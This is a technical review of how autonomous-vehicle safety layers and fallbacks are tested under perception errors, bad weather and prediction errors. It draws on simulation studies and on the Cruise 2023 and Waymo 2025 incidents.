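Researchers can introduce errors at four levels, which differ in cost and in the claims they can support.

| Level | What it captures | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on true positions | Sensitivity to small measurement errors | Almost none | Mechanism |
| Error model of the object list | Missed, false, misplaced and late objects, if the model includes them | Real recordings with known true positions, then cheap to run | Mechanism under realistic errors; ranking and failure after validation |
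| Physical simulation of the sensor | Effects of shapes, materials and weather on the car's own detector | Heavy computing and detailed scene data | Failure, if the simulated sensor matches the real one |
| Recorded or mixed real sensor data | Real sensor noise in the conditions of the day | A vehicle and driving time | Failure, in a small number of situations |

None of them supports a crash-rate claim alone.

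#### Random noise

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) adds errors to the true positions and speeds from the HighwayEnv simulator. It describes these errors as a stand-in for poor perception rather than a simulation of sensors.

A test can easily add perception noise without challenging the safety layer, as a racing study shows. *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers* (Ögretmen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car trained to overtake an opponent that tries to block it. The policy proposes a path for the next 2.5 seconds. If the path would leave the track, turn too tightly or exceed the car's acceleration limits, the safety layer substitutes the most similar feasible path. The researchers added Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) with a standard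 deviation of 0.7 metres per second to the opponent's estimated speed. They tested 1,722 combinations of starting position and blocking style. Infeasible paths ended about 15 percent of runs without the safety layer and none with it.

The experiment shows that the layer can repair plans that a policy makes from noisy data, but it doesn't show how well a layer works when its own checks use noisy data. This layer checks plans only against the track and the car's own limits, so it never uses the noisy measurement of the opponent's speed. It doesn't check for collisions with the opponent, which caused all the remaining failures. The noise was also fairly mild. An error of 0.7 metres per second misplaces the opponent by 1.75 metres at the end of a 2.5-second plan, but if the error changes at every step, as such noise usually does, the car can correct its plan a tenth of a second later.

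Position errors can also be made to last, using the method that *Shift & Drift* (2026) applies to steering and acceleration commands. Its random errors wander and gradually return to their average, with a correlation time of half a second. If a tracker averages ten one-metre position errors over a second, the typical error shrinks to about 0.3 metres when the errors are independent, but only to about 0.75 metres when they wander in this way.

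Independent noise can also cause false alarms, meaning simulated collisions that do not occur with real perception. Wong and colleagues added Gaussian errors to each object's position, size, heading and predicted path, and removed objects at the real system's miss rate. Three seconds ahead, the planned path differed from the one with real perception by 15.9 centimetres on average, compared with 9.5 centimetres without added noise. The noisy version reproduced 93 percent of the real system's collisions, but the published figures imply that nearly two in three of its collisions were false alarms. When a neural network predicted the errors from the surrounding scene instead, the average difference fell to 5.6 centimetres. This version reproduced 74 percent of the real system's collisions, and only about one in six of its collisions were false alarms.

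These results are consistent with the calculation about missed cars. Wong and colleagues compared individual plans, in which a randomly shifted object can easily seem to block the path. They did not measure what happens when an object goes undetected for a second. Tests with independent noise can therefore exaggerate the danger of errors in single frames and still miss the danger of long gaps in detection.

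#### Error models

A perception error model replaces the sensors and the detector with a statistical model of their mistakes:

$$\tilde W=W+\mathcal E$$

The model takes the true scene *W* and returns the scene *W̃* that the car would perceive, including the errors 𝓔. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this formula for random jumps, measurement noise and a bias that stays within a known limit. Some models reviewed in *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) predict each error from the previous one, so they can learn from data how long errors last.

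In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such a model from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recordings from Boston and Singapore with the true objects marked. They ran Apollo's detector on the recordings and compared its output with the marked objects. They estimated the errors separately for zones around the car, each 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and for four levels of visibility. In each case, a Markov chain determines whether the car detects an object, and a bell curve gives the position error.

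They then ran three street scenarios 500 times for each of three models: camera only, lidar only and all sensors together. The car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this difference, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. But it misplaced the pedestrian so badly that Apollo did not predict the collision.

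The model also has limitations. The true positions are marked only twice a second, so the data can't show how long detection gaps last when they are shorter than half a second. The model also can't produce false objects, because it only selects which real objects the car detects.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) models false objects with a neural network that generates errors for the whole scene at once. The network can duplicate a real car at several distances along the camera's line of sight, as camera-based detectors often do, and it can produce errors that affect a group of objects together. When the researchers searched for the plausible errors that would do the most harm, the planner's collision rate rose by up to 85 percent. This result shows how vulnerable the planner is to unusually harmful errors, but it doesn't predict how much ordinary perception errors would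 raise the collision rate.

#### Simulated and real sensor data

Physical sensor simulation calculates what the sensor would record, such as where each laser pulse lands and how much light returns, and the car's perception software then processes the result. This takes a lot of computation because a simulated camera has to match the resolution and frame rate of the real one. Wong and colleagues add that the simulated data must be consistent across all the car's sensors.

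Recorded data contains real sensor noise but can't react to the car. A good score on it also doesn't prove that the system used its sensors well. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that some planners scored almost as well on recorded data with their cameras blanked. Mixed reality can react to the car, but it is too slow for large numbers of runs.

### Which errors cause crashes?

At the simulated junction, Nascimento and colleagues compared six kinds of error:

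| Added error | Odds of a crash, relative to no added error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| All positions rotated | 2.52 |
| False vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| All distances wrong by the same factor | 1.46 (could be chance) |

The order would probably differ at another junction. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a crash by 7.23, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle in the line made crashes rarer. Errors in perceived distance had no clear effect on crashes, but they reduced the smallest gap to another vehicle by 1.52 metres from an average of 8.62, a danger that a count of collisions would not show.

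A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on crashes, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a crash. A test can accidentally hide delay if it timestamps each detected object with the time the sensor recorded it, because the result then leaves out computing time. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) explains that a test must instead use the time the planner receives the object. An object that arrives late then counts as missed until it arrives.

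The rotation errors show why it matters whether errors affect several objects together. A misaligned camera shifts every object in the same direction. At a distance of 50 metres, an error of 5 degrees shifts a car's perceived position sideways by 4.4 metres, more than the width of a lane. If a simulator instead gives each object its own random error, some cars will appear too far left and others too far right, and the layer may detect that the scene is inconsistent.

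Identity errors can be dangerous even if the car detects everything. To estimate a pedestrian's speed, the tracker must recognise the same pedestrian from one frame to the next. Piazzoni and colleagues ran another test in 2020 in which Apollo detected a jaywalker in every frame but sometimes treated the jaywalker as a new object. As the probability of this error approached one half, Apollo could not estimate the jaywalker's speed and did not brake. The researchers compare this with the failure that led an experimental automated car to hit and kill a jaywalker in March 2018.

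In the car-following test, frequent short interruptions did little harm because the vehicle ahead was already in the car's path. The jaywalker was still moving toward the car's path, so Apollo had to know the jaywalker's speed. How realistic the errors must be therefore depends on the situation as well as the sensor.

### Rain, fog and low sun

Weather changes how often errors occur and which objects they affect. For example, low sun can blind a camera, and rain can weaken lidar reflections (Hartmann, Bahn and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles*).

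Fog shows why a single miss rate for each kind of weather isn't enough. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5 percent of a light beam remains. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a lidar pulse that travels to a car 50 metres away and back covers 100 metres, so the sensor receives about 5 percent of the light it would in clear air. For a car 25 metres away, it receives about 22 percent. A test that adds the same miss rate at every distance would make nearby cars too hard to detect and distant ones too easy.

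Bad weather can also affect several sensors at once. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a car 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 1 percent of the time. Now suppose each misses 2 percent of cars in clear air and 82 percent in thick fog, and fog is present 10 percent of the time. Each sensor still misses 10 percent overall, but both miss the same car almost 7 percent of the time. A simulator that gives each sensor its own independent errors would greatly overstate the benefit of having two.

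Spray can also create false objects, since a lidar may detect the cloud of water behind a lorry as a solid obstacle. The cloud moves with the lorry, so this error can last as long as the car follows the lorry. Adding noise to the positions of real vehicles can't reproduce this error.

Many weather tests add artificial effects to recorded images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) used artificial snow to test a method that adapts a driving system while it runs. The collision rate fell from 6.58 to 3.43 percent for one system, ST-P3, and from 0.97 to 0.84 percent for another, UniAD. This supports the claim that the method reduces collisions in artificial snow, but whether it would help in real snow depends on how closely the two match, which can only be checked with recordings made in real snow.

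### Checking a simulated sensor against a real one

In the model-car experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues compared simulated depth-sensor readings with real ones. For obstacles, the simulated depth was wrong by 0.11 metres on average and 1.07 metres at worst. An average can look acceptable even if it includes an error large enough to cause a collision.

They also checked how well virtual obstacles in mixed reality lined up with real ones in the camera image. Their measure divides the area that the two outlines share by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match. As the distance increased from 40 to 160 centimetres, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.68 for one obstacle and from 0.75 to 0.29 for two. Good alignment of one nearby object is therefore weak evidence that several distant ones will align well.

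Simulators that don't run a detector need a different check. Hartmann and colleagues describe GEMSTAR, a simulator that treats a road user as detectable if enough camera pixels, lidar points or radar points fall on it. The thresholds are assumptions. To validate the radar threshold, for example, researchers would have to place real vehicles at various distances and angles, count the radar points on each vehicle and record whether a real detector finds it. They would have to repeat this in rain, because the number of points needed for detection may change along with the number received.

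### Does the planner need realistic sensors at all?

In many driving systems, the planner receives a list of objects rather than an image. If the list contains the errors that real perception would make, the planner will behave as it would on the road, even if the simulated street looks crude. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to an earlier study of emergency braking. The model-car experiment supports it, since the modular system's failures disappeared once its planner received the true obstacle positions. The argument does not apply to end-to-end systems, which have no object list.

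Even for modular systems, the argument assumes that someone knows which errors to simulate. An error model fitted to recordings from dry roads contains no information about spray, so using it in a simulated storm is guesswork. Physical simulation can calculate how water scatters light, but its results also need checking because the detector may react differently to simulated sensor data. Both methods therefore need real measurements from the new conditions. An error model also describes only one version of one detector, so developers have to check it again after each perception update.

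Piazzoni and colleagues' 2023 paper sets a strict standard for this check, under which an error model is valid only if the car behaves much as it would with its real perception system. Properly checking a model built from real data requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but, according to the paper, arguably less effective. Comparing only the miss rate can't distinguish the two detectors in the calculation above, because both miss 10 percent of frames. The comparison must at least include how long the gaps last.

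Comparing short blackouts takes little driving data. If misses come in runs as in the calculation, an hour of driving behind another vehicle contains about 97 blackouts of a second or longer, enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur. Blackouts of five seconds or longer would occur only about once in 78 hours. A developer with a few hours of recordings in fog could therefore check the one-second blackouts but would have to rely on the model for the longest and most dangerous ones.

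## How can a test show that a safe fallback exists when it is needed?

When a car cannot detect nearby traffic for several seconds, its safety layer can no longer determine which actions are safe, and the car depends on its fallback. The guarantees for CPSS and LILAC+ assume that an acceptable fallback always exists, but on a slippery road or in dense traffic, every available action may be dangerous. The hardest part, showing that a fallback exists, is therefore left to testing.

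### Substitute actions, stored trajectories and minimal-risk manoeuvres

Engineers use the word "fallback" for three things. The first is a substitute action, which lasts for one decision. CPSS, for example, replaces a risky manoeuvre with the one that has the lowest predicted risk and chooses again a second later. The second is a stored trajectory, a complete plan computed in advance that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill with free road ahead. The third is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which ends or interrupts the trip, for instance by pulling over and switching on the hazard lights.

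These fallbacks fail in different ways. A substitute action can be safe for the next second but leave the car with no safe action after that. A stored trajectory can go out of date when another driver does something unexpected. A minimal-risk manoeuvre can end in a dangerous place. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that stopping as a fallback assumes that less motion means less risk and that other road users can adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. Neither assumption holds for a car that stops just beyond a blind bend on a motorway.

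### The same brakes on two roads

Whether braking is a feasible fallback depends on the road. A car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a* needs the distance

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. On a dry road, where it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 75 metres to stop, for a total of 90. On a slippery road, where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the total is 165 metres.

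With 100 metres of free road, the car can therefore stop in time on the dry surface but not on the slippery one, where it would reach the obstacle at almost 20 metres per second (71 km/h). On the dry surface it would have only 10 metres to spare, so a trigger that comes a third of a second late would use up the margin.

On the slippery road, the car could stop within 100 metres only if it was travelling at about 23 metres per second or less. At higher speeds, it would have to slow down before anything went wrong. A safety layer therefore has to restrict ordinary driving so that the fallback stays feasible, rather than wait for an emergency.

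### Recursive feasibility

A safety layer is recursively feasible if having a safe fallback at one step guarantees having one at the next. Checking only that the next step is free of collisions is much weaker. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a dry road needs 90 metres to stop, and decides once a second whether to brake. A broken-down lorry stands 120 metres ahead. A check that looks one second ahead finds no collision at 120, 90 or 60 metres from the lorry. It first finds one at 30 metres, when the car can no longer stop in time. A recursively feasible layer lets the car continue at 120 metres, because it will still have 90 metres to stop one second later, and makes it brake at 90 metres.

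Proofs of recursive feasibility usually reuse the previous plan, as in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Suppose the car has a safe five-second plan that ends at a standstill, and it carries out the first tenth of a second. The remaining 4.9 seconds, followed by standing still, are a safe plan for the next step. The planner can use this plan whenever it doesn't find a better one.

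*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the idea to roads where parked cars or buildings hide part of the traffic. At each step, the planner looks for a plan that makes good progress and still leaves a safe fallback at the next step, wherever other road users might have moved by then. If the planner finds one, the car follows it; otherwise, the car follows the fallback stored at the previous step. A safe trajectory always exists, provided that the car starts in a safe state and that the regions computed for other road users contain every position they can reach.

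In practice, the planner limits each road user's predicted region to movements that traffic rules allow. This keeps the car from freezing whenever somebody could swerve into it, but the proof then doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light. A test should include such drivers and record how often a road user leaves the predicted region. Once that happens, the proof no longer applies to the run, even if there is no crash.

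In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of emergency behaviour that other papers often mix up. A backup policy brings the vehicle to a set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely, while a fallback policy only has to keep it safe over a limited prediction period, perhaps a few seconds. Sets of indefinitely safe states are hard to construct when obstacles appear and road grip changes, so their filter simulates a library of fallback policies at every moment and uses one that stays safe over the prediction period. In simulations that included highway driving with abrupt changes in grip, the filter failed less often than the alternatives they tested. However, passing the check now doesn't guarantee that any policy in the library will pass after the next sensor update, and the analysis assumes that the perceived safe area already allows for sensing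 errors.

Most designs also need a last resort for when no trajectory passes the check. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car then brakes conservatively, and this braking is exempt from the check that every other trajectory must pass. This is reasonable because the car has to do something, but it means that the action used in the worst moments has the least evidence to support it.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

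*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) deals with a fallback that has to work after perception has failed. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The paper's method has four parts.

1. The designer chooses a perception error set, which contains all the errors the controller must tolerate in normal operation. Any larger error counts as a perception fault.
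2. The designer also chooses a recovery set. Once inside it, the vehicle can stay safe without the failed perception system, using only simple measurements such as its own speed. For a drone that delivers parcels, the recovery set could be all positions on the ground away from roads.
3. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set for every tolerated perception error and every disturbance, such as wind, within known limits.
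4. A monitor watches for signs of a perception fault. If it raises an alarm, the vehicle follows the fallback plan from the previous step.

In symbols, the fallback plan has to satisfy

$$\mathcal R_k\subseteq\mathcal X\ \ (k=0,\dots,T),\qquad \mathcal R_{T+1}\subseteq\mathcal X_R,\qquad u_t=u_t^F$$

Here 𝓡_k contains every state the vehicle could be in after *k* steps of the fallback, 𝓧 contains the allowed states, and 𝓧_R is the recovery set. The last condition requires the normal action *u* and the first fallback action *u^F* to be the same. Without it, the normal action could take the vehicle to a state from which the fallback plan no longer works.

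In one simulation, a drone must cross a busy road without landing on it. An ordinary controller keeps flying and looks for a landing place only after its vision fails, when it is too late to avoid landing on the road. The fallback-safe controller slows down before the road and crosses only once it has found a plan that reaches the far side without vision.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor, because the fallback must start before or at the moment of the fault. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on runs in which they know the true state. The probability that a new run stays safe is then at least

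$$1-\delta-\frac{1}{N+1}-D$$

The designer chooses δ, the tolerated risk of a missed fault. *N* is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault, and *D*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the faults in use differ from those in calibration. With δ at 0.05, 49 runs with a fault and no difference, the bound is 93 percent. If *D* is 0.3, perhaps because the designer calibrated in rain and the vehicle meets fog, the bound drops to 63 percent. No one can put a tight limit on *D* without further assumptions. Very small risks also require a lot of data. For a total risk of one in a thousand, the monitor needs at least 1,000 calibration runs with a fault to do better than raising an alarm every time.

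In the main experiment, an aircraft taxied along a simulated runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. In the tests, the weather could turn to rain or snow during a run. The error set allowed estimates to be off by up to 1.3 metres sideways and 7 degrees in heading. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the researchers evaluated the monitor on 900 more. The share of missed faults stayed within the predicted bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even at a risk tolerance of 5 percent. At a tolerance of 10 percent, no aircraft left the permitted area. In more than 80 percent of the runs in which the fallback took over, the aircraft would have failed without it.

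This is good evidence for the mechanism claim, but the setting suits the method. The experiment assumed that the aircraft always knew its exact speed, and an aircraft stopped on an otherwise empty runway is safe. Stopping in a motorway lane isn't safe for a car, so its recovery set would have to be something like "stopped on the hard shoulder", which a car that has lost its cameras may not be able to reach.

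### Does adding a fallback help in traffic?

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at a self-driving division of Toyota ran an early test of a fallback on real streets. They trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based fallback layer, which checked each planned path against physical limits and traffic rules, and for likely collisions. If a path failed, the layer generated alternatives that kept a steady speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop, and it chose the acceptable one closest to the original.

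| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95 percent, while passive behaviour rose by 29.5 percent. A car counted as passive if it was behind the recorded human driver's position and more than 5 metres per second slower. Vitelli and colleagues consider this increase necessary to reduce collisions. The simulation may have understated the risks of passive driving, because other vehicles followed their recorded paths but could brake for the tested car. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the driver behind an unexpectedly slow car reacts late or tries to overtake.

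They also describe a simulated case in which the fallback failed. The layer let the planner bring the car close to the dividing line, and then an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. By then, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from that vehicle, because the layer had approved each step without keeping a good escape maneuver available.

The researchers then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control about 7.9 percent of the time. This shows that the layer could run in a real car, but the distance is too short to confirm the simulated collision rate. At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would average 0.7 collisions in 150 miles, so having none would not be surprising.

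A newer study shows how a fallback can get weaker without any change to its software. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested filters for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The fallback, used if no acceptable action exists or the calculation fails, is to brake as hard as the car's limits allow. This braking command slows the standard simulated car at about 4 metres per second squared. It slows a heavier car that responds more weakly to commands at only 2.5, leaving aside slope and air resistance.

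The filter that adapted to recent prediction errors kept a safe distance throughout the run in 94.3 percent of 2,400 runs, compared with 74.4 percent for a filter that assumed one fixed vehicle model. A non-adaptive filter that checked each action against eight possible combinations of weight, slope and response reached 99.0 percent. All the filters read the true state from the simulator. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the fallback was feasible, though they logged violations of that assumption.

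### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h). The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis is in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, concluded that this impact may have been unavoidable. The car stopped, but less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres.

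The car could have safely made an emergency stop, but its software selected the wrong fallback. Just before the impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the laser scanners that the collision detector relied on. Without an accurate position for her, the software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the rules required a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the location because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map. The car finally stopped when the software detected inconsistent wheel speeds and treated them as a fault in the car.

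Many simulated tests could not have shown this failure. A merge-v0 run ends at the first collision, so it would have ended before the car moved off again. In a test that gave the collision detector true positions, the detector would have recorded a frontal impact and the car would have stayed where it was. Exponent also found that the unstable classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging, because the car responded the same way to every object that wasn't a vehicle. The error that mattered was in position, and a perception error model that produced only missed and misclassified objects would have left it out.

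### Many cars that stopped at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited for an answer.

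Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, totaling at least 53 hours. More than 96 percent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Not every stop was at a dark signal, and some were due to ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with vehicles.

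*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency adds that the effects of the stopped cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

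Waiting a few seconds for confirmation is a sensible fallback for one car at a junction. It stopped working because hundreds of cars depended on the same remote staff. If the staff can answer ten requests a minute and eight arrive, hardly any car waits. But if twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 12 minutes. A simulation of one car with a typical response time would not produce this queue. The cars also got in each other's way, and clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

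As with Waymo's recalls, the lack of matching simulated runs keeps both events from testing the failure claim.

### A procedure for testing the fallback

It is better to force the fallback at many points in every scenario than to test it only when the safety layer happens to call for it. In merge-v0, a tester could save the state at each of the eleven decisions and start the fallback from each one, using every combination of three levels of road grip and four reaction times for the driver behind. That makes 132 short runs per scenario. If the fallback fails from a state that the layer had approved, the layer isn't recursively feasible, even if the original run ended safely.

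The test should apply the same perception fault to the fallback's trigger and to its manoeuvre. If a blackout hides a lorry, it should delay the alarm and hide the lorry from the software that picks the escape route. The simulator should use the true positions only to score the result. The tester should also start some fallbacks late, and others because the planner missed its deadline. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes keeping alternative trajectories ready for missed deadlines.

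Simulated traffic behind the car has to react as real drivers do. The test will show crashes that real drivers would avoid if the vehicles behind are replayed from recordings and never brake, and it will miss real crashes if the simulated drivers react instantly. If two cars travel at 30 metres per second and brake equally hard, the one behind needs 30 metres of gap for every second of its driver's reaction time. With a gap of 40 metres, a driver who reacts in one second stops in time, but one who takes a second and a half does not. The test therefore needs a realistic spread of reaction times, because using only the average would make this fallback look safe.

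A test run should continue after the car has stopped. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Automated vehicles* (2026) examines how a car starts driving again after a stop, and finds cases in which the operator can only leave it in a dangerous position or move it at dangerously high risk, neither of which is acceptable. A test can include this choice only if it runs until the car has driven on or someone has removed it. For a robotaxi company, some tests should also include many cars that share one remote team.

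### What to count

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with no admissible action | Steps at which no action passes the check, divided by all steps | A check that is too lenient makes it look low |
| Fallback success rate | Fallbacks that keep the car safe until the danger is over, divided by all fallbacks started | Forcing many fallbacks on an empty road makes it look high |
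| Intervention frequency | Steps at which the layer overrules the policy, divided by all steps | It is low for a good policy, but also for a layer that misses hazards |
| Time stopped in a dangerous place | Minutes spent stationary in a traffic lane, at a junction or in the way of emergency vehicles | An average hides a few very long stops |

Testers should report fallbacks they forced separately from those the system started itself, since only the latter show how often the car gets into trouble in the simulated traffic. The causes also matter because they need different fixes. A faster or more reliable program could prevent fallbacks caused by failed calculations, but if fallbacks start because no action was admissible, the layer has to act earlier.

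California's regulator already counts every stop of at least 120 seconds in which a driverless car can't proceed without outside help, which is a usable starting point for measuring time spent in dangerous places. A test would also need to record where the car stopped, because a two-minute stop is harmless in a parking bay but can be dangerous across the exit of a fire station.

Even if a fallback is rarely needed, its failures can account for a large share of collisions. Suppose 1,000 merge-v0 runs contain 11,000 decisions, and at 55 of them, or 0.5 percent, no action is admissible. If the fallback succeeds in 80 percent of these cases, 11 fail. If each failure caused a crash in a different run, the collision rate would be 1.1 percent, close to the 1.2 percent that CPSS recorded in that task. Readers can't tell from the published tables whether failed fallbacks account for nearly all the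 collisions that remain with a safety layer or almost none.

All four measures support the mechanism claim when they come from a simulator. Part of the failure claim is unusually easy to check, because an engineer can command an emergency stop on a closed track at any time, with no hazard present. Repeating the stop on dry and wet surfaces shows whether the simulated stopping distances are right. It does not show whether the driving system would select a stop without that command, the step at which the Cruise car failed.

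## What does prediction error say about safety?

A safety layer starts its fallback only when it predicts danger, so a wrong prediction can leave a good fallback unused. Researchers usually judge predictions by their average error, which is a weak measure of safety because it weights harmless and dangerous errors equally and most driving is uneventful.

### Three predictions and their error measures

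A safety layer may predict where other road users will go, how much clearance the car will have, and which context comes next.

For the paths of road users, the usual measures are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, define them as

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_T}{T},\qquad \text{FDE}=e_T$$

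Here each *e* is the straight-line distance between the predicted and true position at one of *T* successive moments. If a predictor misplaces a cyclist by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at three moments, the ADE is 1 metre and the FDE is 1.5 metres. Many predictors output several possible paths, often six, and a variant called minADE scores only the closest one. If a van pulls out, a predictor can therefore score well even if it gave that path the lowest probability of the six, but a planner that uses only the most likely path would not have braked.

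For clearance, FC-Goal trains its network with the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. The aim is a deliberately low estimate that the true clearance will usually exceed. If *u* is the true clearance minus the predicted one, the loss is

$$\rho_q(u)=\begin{cases}q\,u & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ (1-q)\,|u| & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

With *q* at 0.1, predicting 1 metre too little costs 0.1 and predicting 1 metre too much costs 0.9.

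FC-Goal measures context error as the distance between the forecast list of numbers and the list that its encoder (the network that infers the context) produces at the start of the next drive. This distance has no physical unit, and it compares the system with itself because both lists depend on the encoder. If the encoder gave every drive nearly the same numbers, the forecasts would be almost perfect but useless. Tomashevskiy guards against this by also training the encoder to help predict the next state of the traffic, but the context error alone would not reveal the problem.

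### Equal average error, opposite risk

Suppose one predictor always underestimates clearance by 2 metres and another always overestimates it by 2 metres. A vehicle is about to come 1 metre inside the required safe distance, so the true clearance is −1 metre.

| | Too little clearance | Too much clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2 m | 2 m |
| Forecast | −3 m | +1 m |
| Layer's decision | Reject the action | Approve the action |
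| Quantile loss (*q* = 0.1) | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The first predictor will sometimes make the car brake unnecessarily, while the second will make dangerous actions appear safe. Displacement error doesn't distinguish such predictors either, because it is the same whether a pedestrian's predicted position is off by a metre towards the pavement or towards the car.

The quantile loss does separate them, but it is still an average. A predictor that is always 1 metre too low has a loss of 0.10. So does one that is 0.1 metres too low in 99 percent of cases and 10 metres too high in the rest. With one decision a second, the second predictor would overestimate the clearance by 10 metres about once every 100 seconds.

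### Do better predictions lead to better driving?

Tran and colleagues tested eight predictors in a simulated car, each with two planners. Errors on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, predictors with larger errors tended to drive better, though this could be chance. Errors measured while the car drove in interactive traffic correlated much more strongly with performance. The researchers attribute 70 to 77 percent of the mismatch to the difference between the dataset and the situations the car meets while driving. This difference arises because the predictor affects how the car drives, which changes how other road users respond and leads to situations that are not in the dataset. But the performance score averages safety, speed and comfort, so it doesn't isolate safety.

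Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, included a perfect predictor in their tests. They replayed recorded traffic in 50 interactive scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, so they could give the planner the exact future movements of all other road users. With perfect predictions, a planner that used only the most likely path of each road user still caused collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes. A second planner, which kept a contingency plan for each likely movement, caused a collision in 1. With a crude predictor that ignores the road and the other traffic, the numbers rose to 9 and 2. Fifty scenes is a small sample, but the second planner had fewer collisions with every predictor tested. Perfect predictions are therefore not enough for safety, and a planner that allows for errors can do well with mediocre predictions.

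The same study shows that a benchmark average can understate a predictor's error in interactive scenes, where accuracy matters most. The most accurate predictor had an average error of 0.50 metres on ordinary test data (counting the best of its six paths) and 0.87 metres in those scenes.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained many sizes of one model design and found that open-loop error and the number of failed closed-loop simulations both fell as they used more computing power. They suggest that earlier studies found no link between the two measures because those studies compared different designs. This seems right, and it means that lower error is a good sign when developers enlarge the same model but a poor basis for choosing between designs. A failure could be a collision or much more or less progress than the human driver made, so the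 result doesn't show that collisions fell.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between errors in the car's own planned path (displacement error) and closed-loop driving scores. An open-loop score based on whether each plan would make the car collide, leave the road or make too little progress explained about 70 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores. Adding a second round of tests, from artificial viewpoints near where the first plan would have taken the car, raised this to 80 percent.

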